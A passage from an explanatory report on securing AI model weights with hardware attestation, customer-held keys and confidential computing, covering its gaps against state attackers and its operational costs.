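3. The developer's key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects.
4. If they match, the server releases the key to the weights. If not, it refuses and raises an alarm.

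An intruder who tampers with the protected software should fail the third step. However, the fingerprint normally covers only that software, so intruders who control the rest of the host but leave the protected software alone will pass the check. If the chip works as designed, they see only encrypted memory. Attestation can thus prevent the theft in Case A without alerting the developer to the intruders.

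The hardware still falls short of what the most valuable models need. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out protections that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable state attackers. Its chapter *Security architecture* points out that NVIDIA's Blackwell AI chips rely on a protected area in the computer's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, so a flaw in that processor could expose the weights. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist, which matters when the weights are kept in someone else's building. Current systems have no defence against an attacker who combines several permitted operations to get data out.

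Researchers are working on designs that do not require trusting the main processor. The same chapter describes one from 2024, Ascend-CC, in which the AI chip protects its own memory. According to SecurityWeek, RAND's 2024 study had called for hardware that decrypts weights for use but never releases them unencrypted.

Running these measures also creates problems. The model cannot restart if the key server fails, and a developer that loses the key also loses the weights. Every routine update to the protected software changes its fingerprint, so the developer will get repeated false alarms unless the provider announces updates in advance. A small developer may find these measures hard to run, but if its provider offers customer-held keys, it can use them without negotiating.

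Even a developer that can afford all of this has reason to want notice. Intruders who hold an encrypted copy of the weights can wait for a key to leak or for someone to find a flaw in the chip. A developer that knows about the theft can destroy the old key, check who had access to it, and treat the next report of a flaw in that chip as an emergency.
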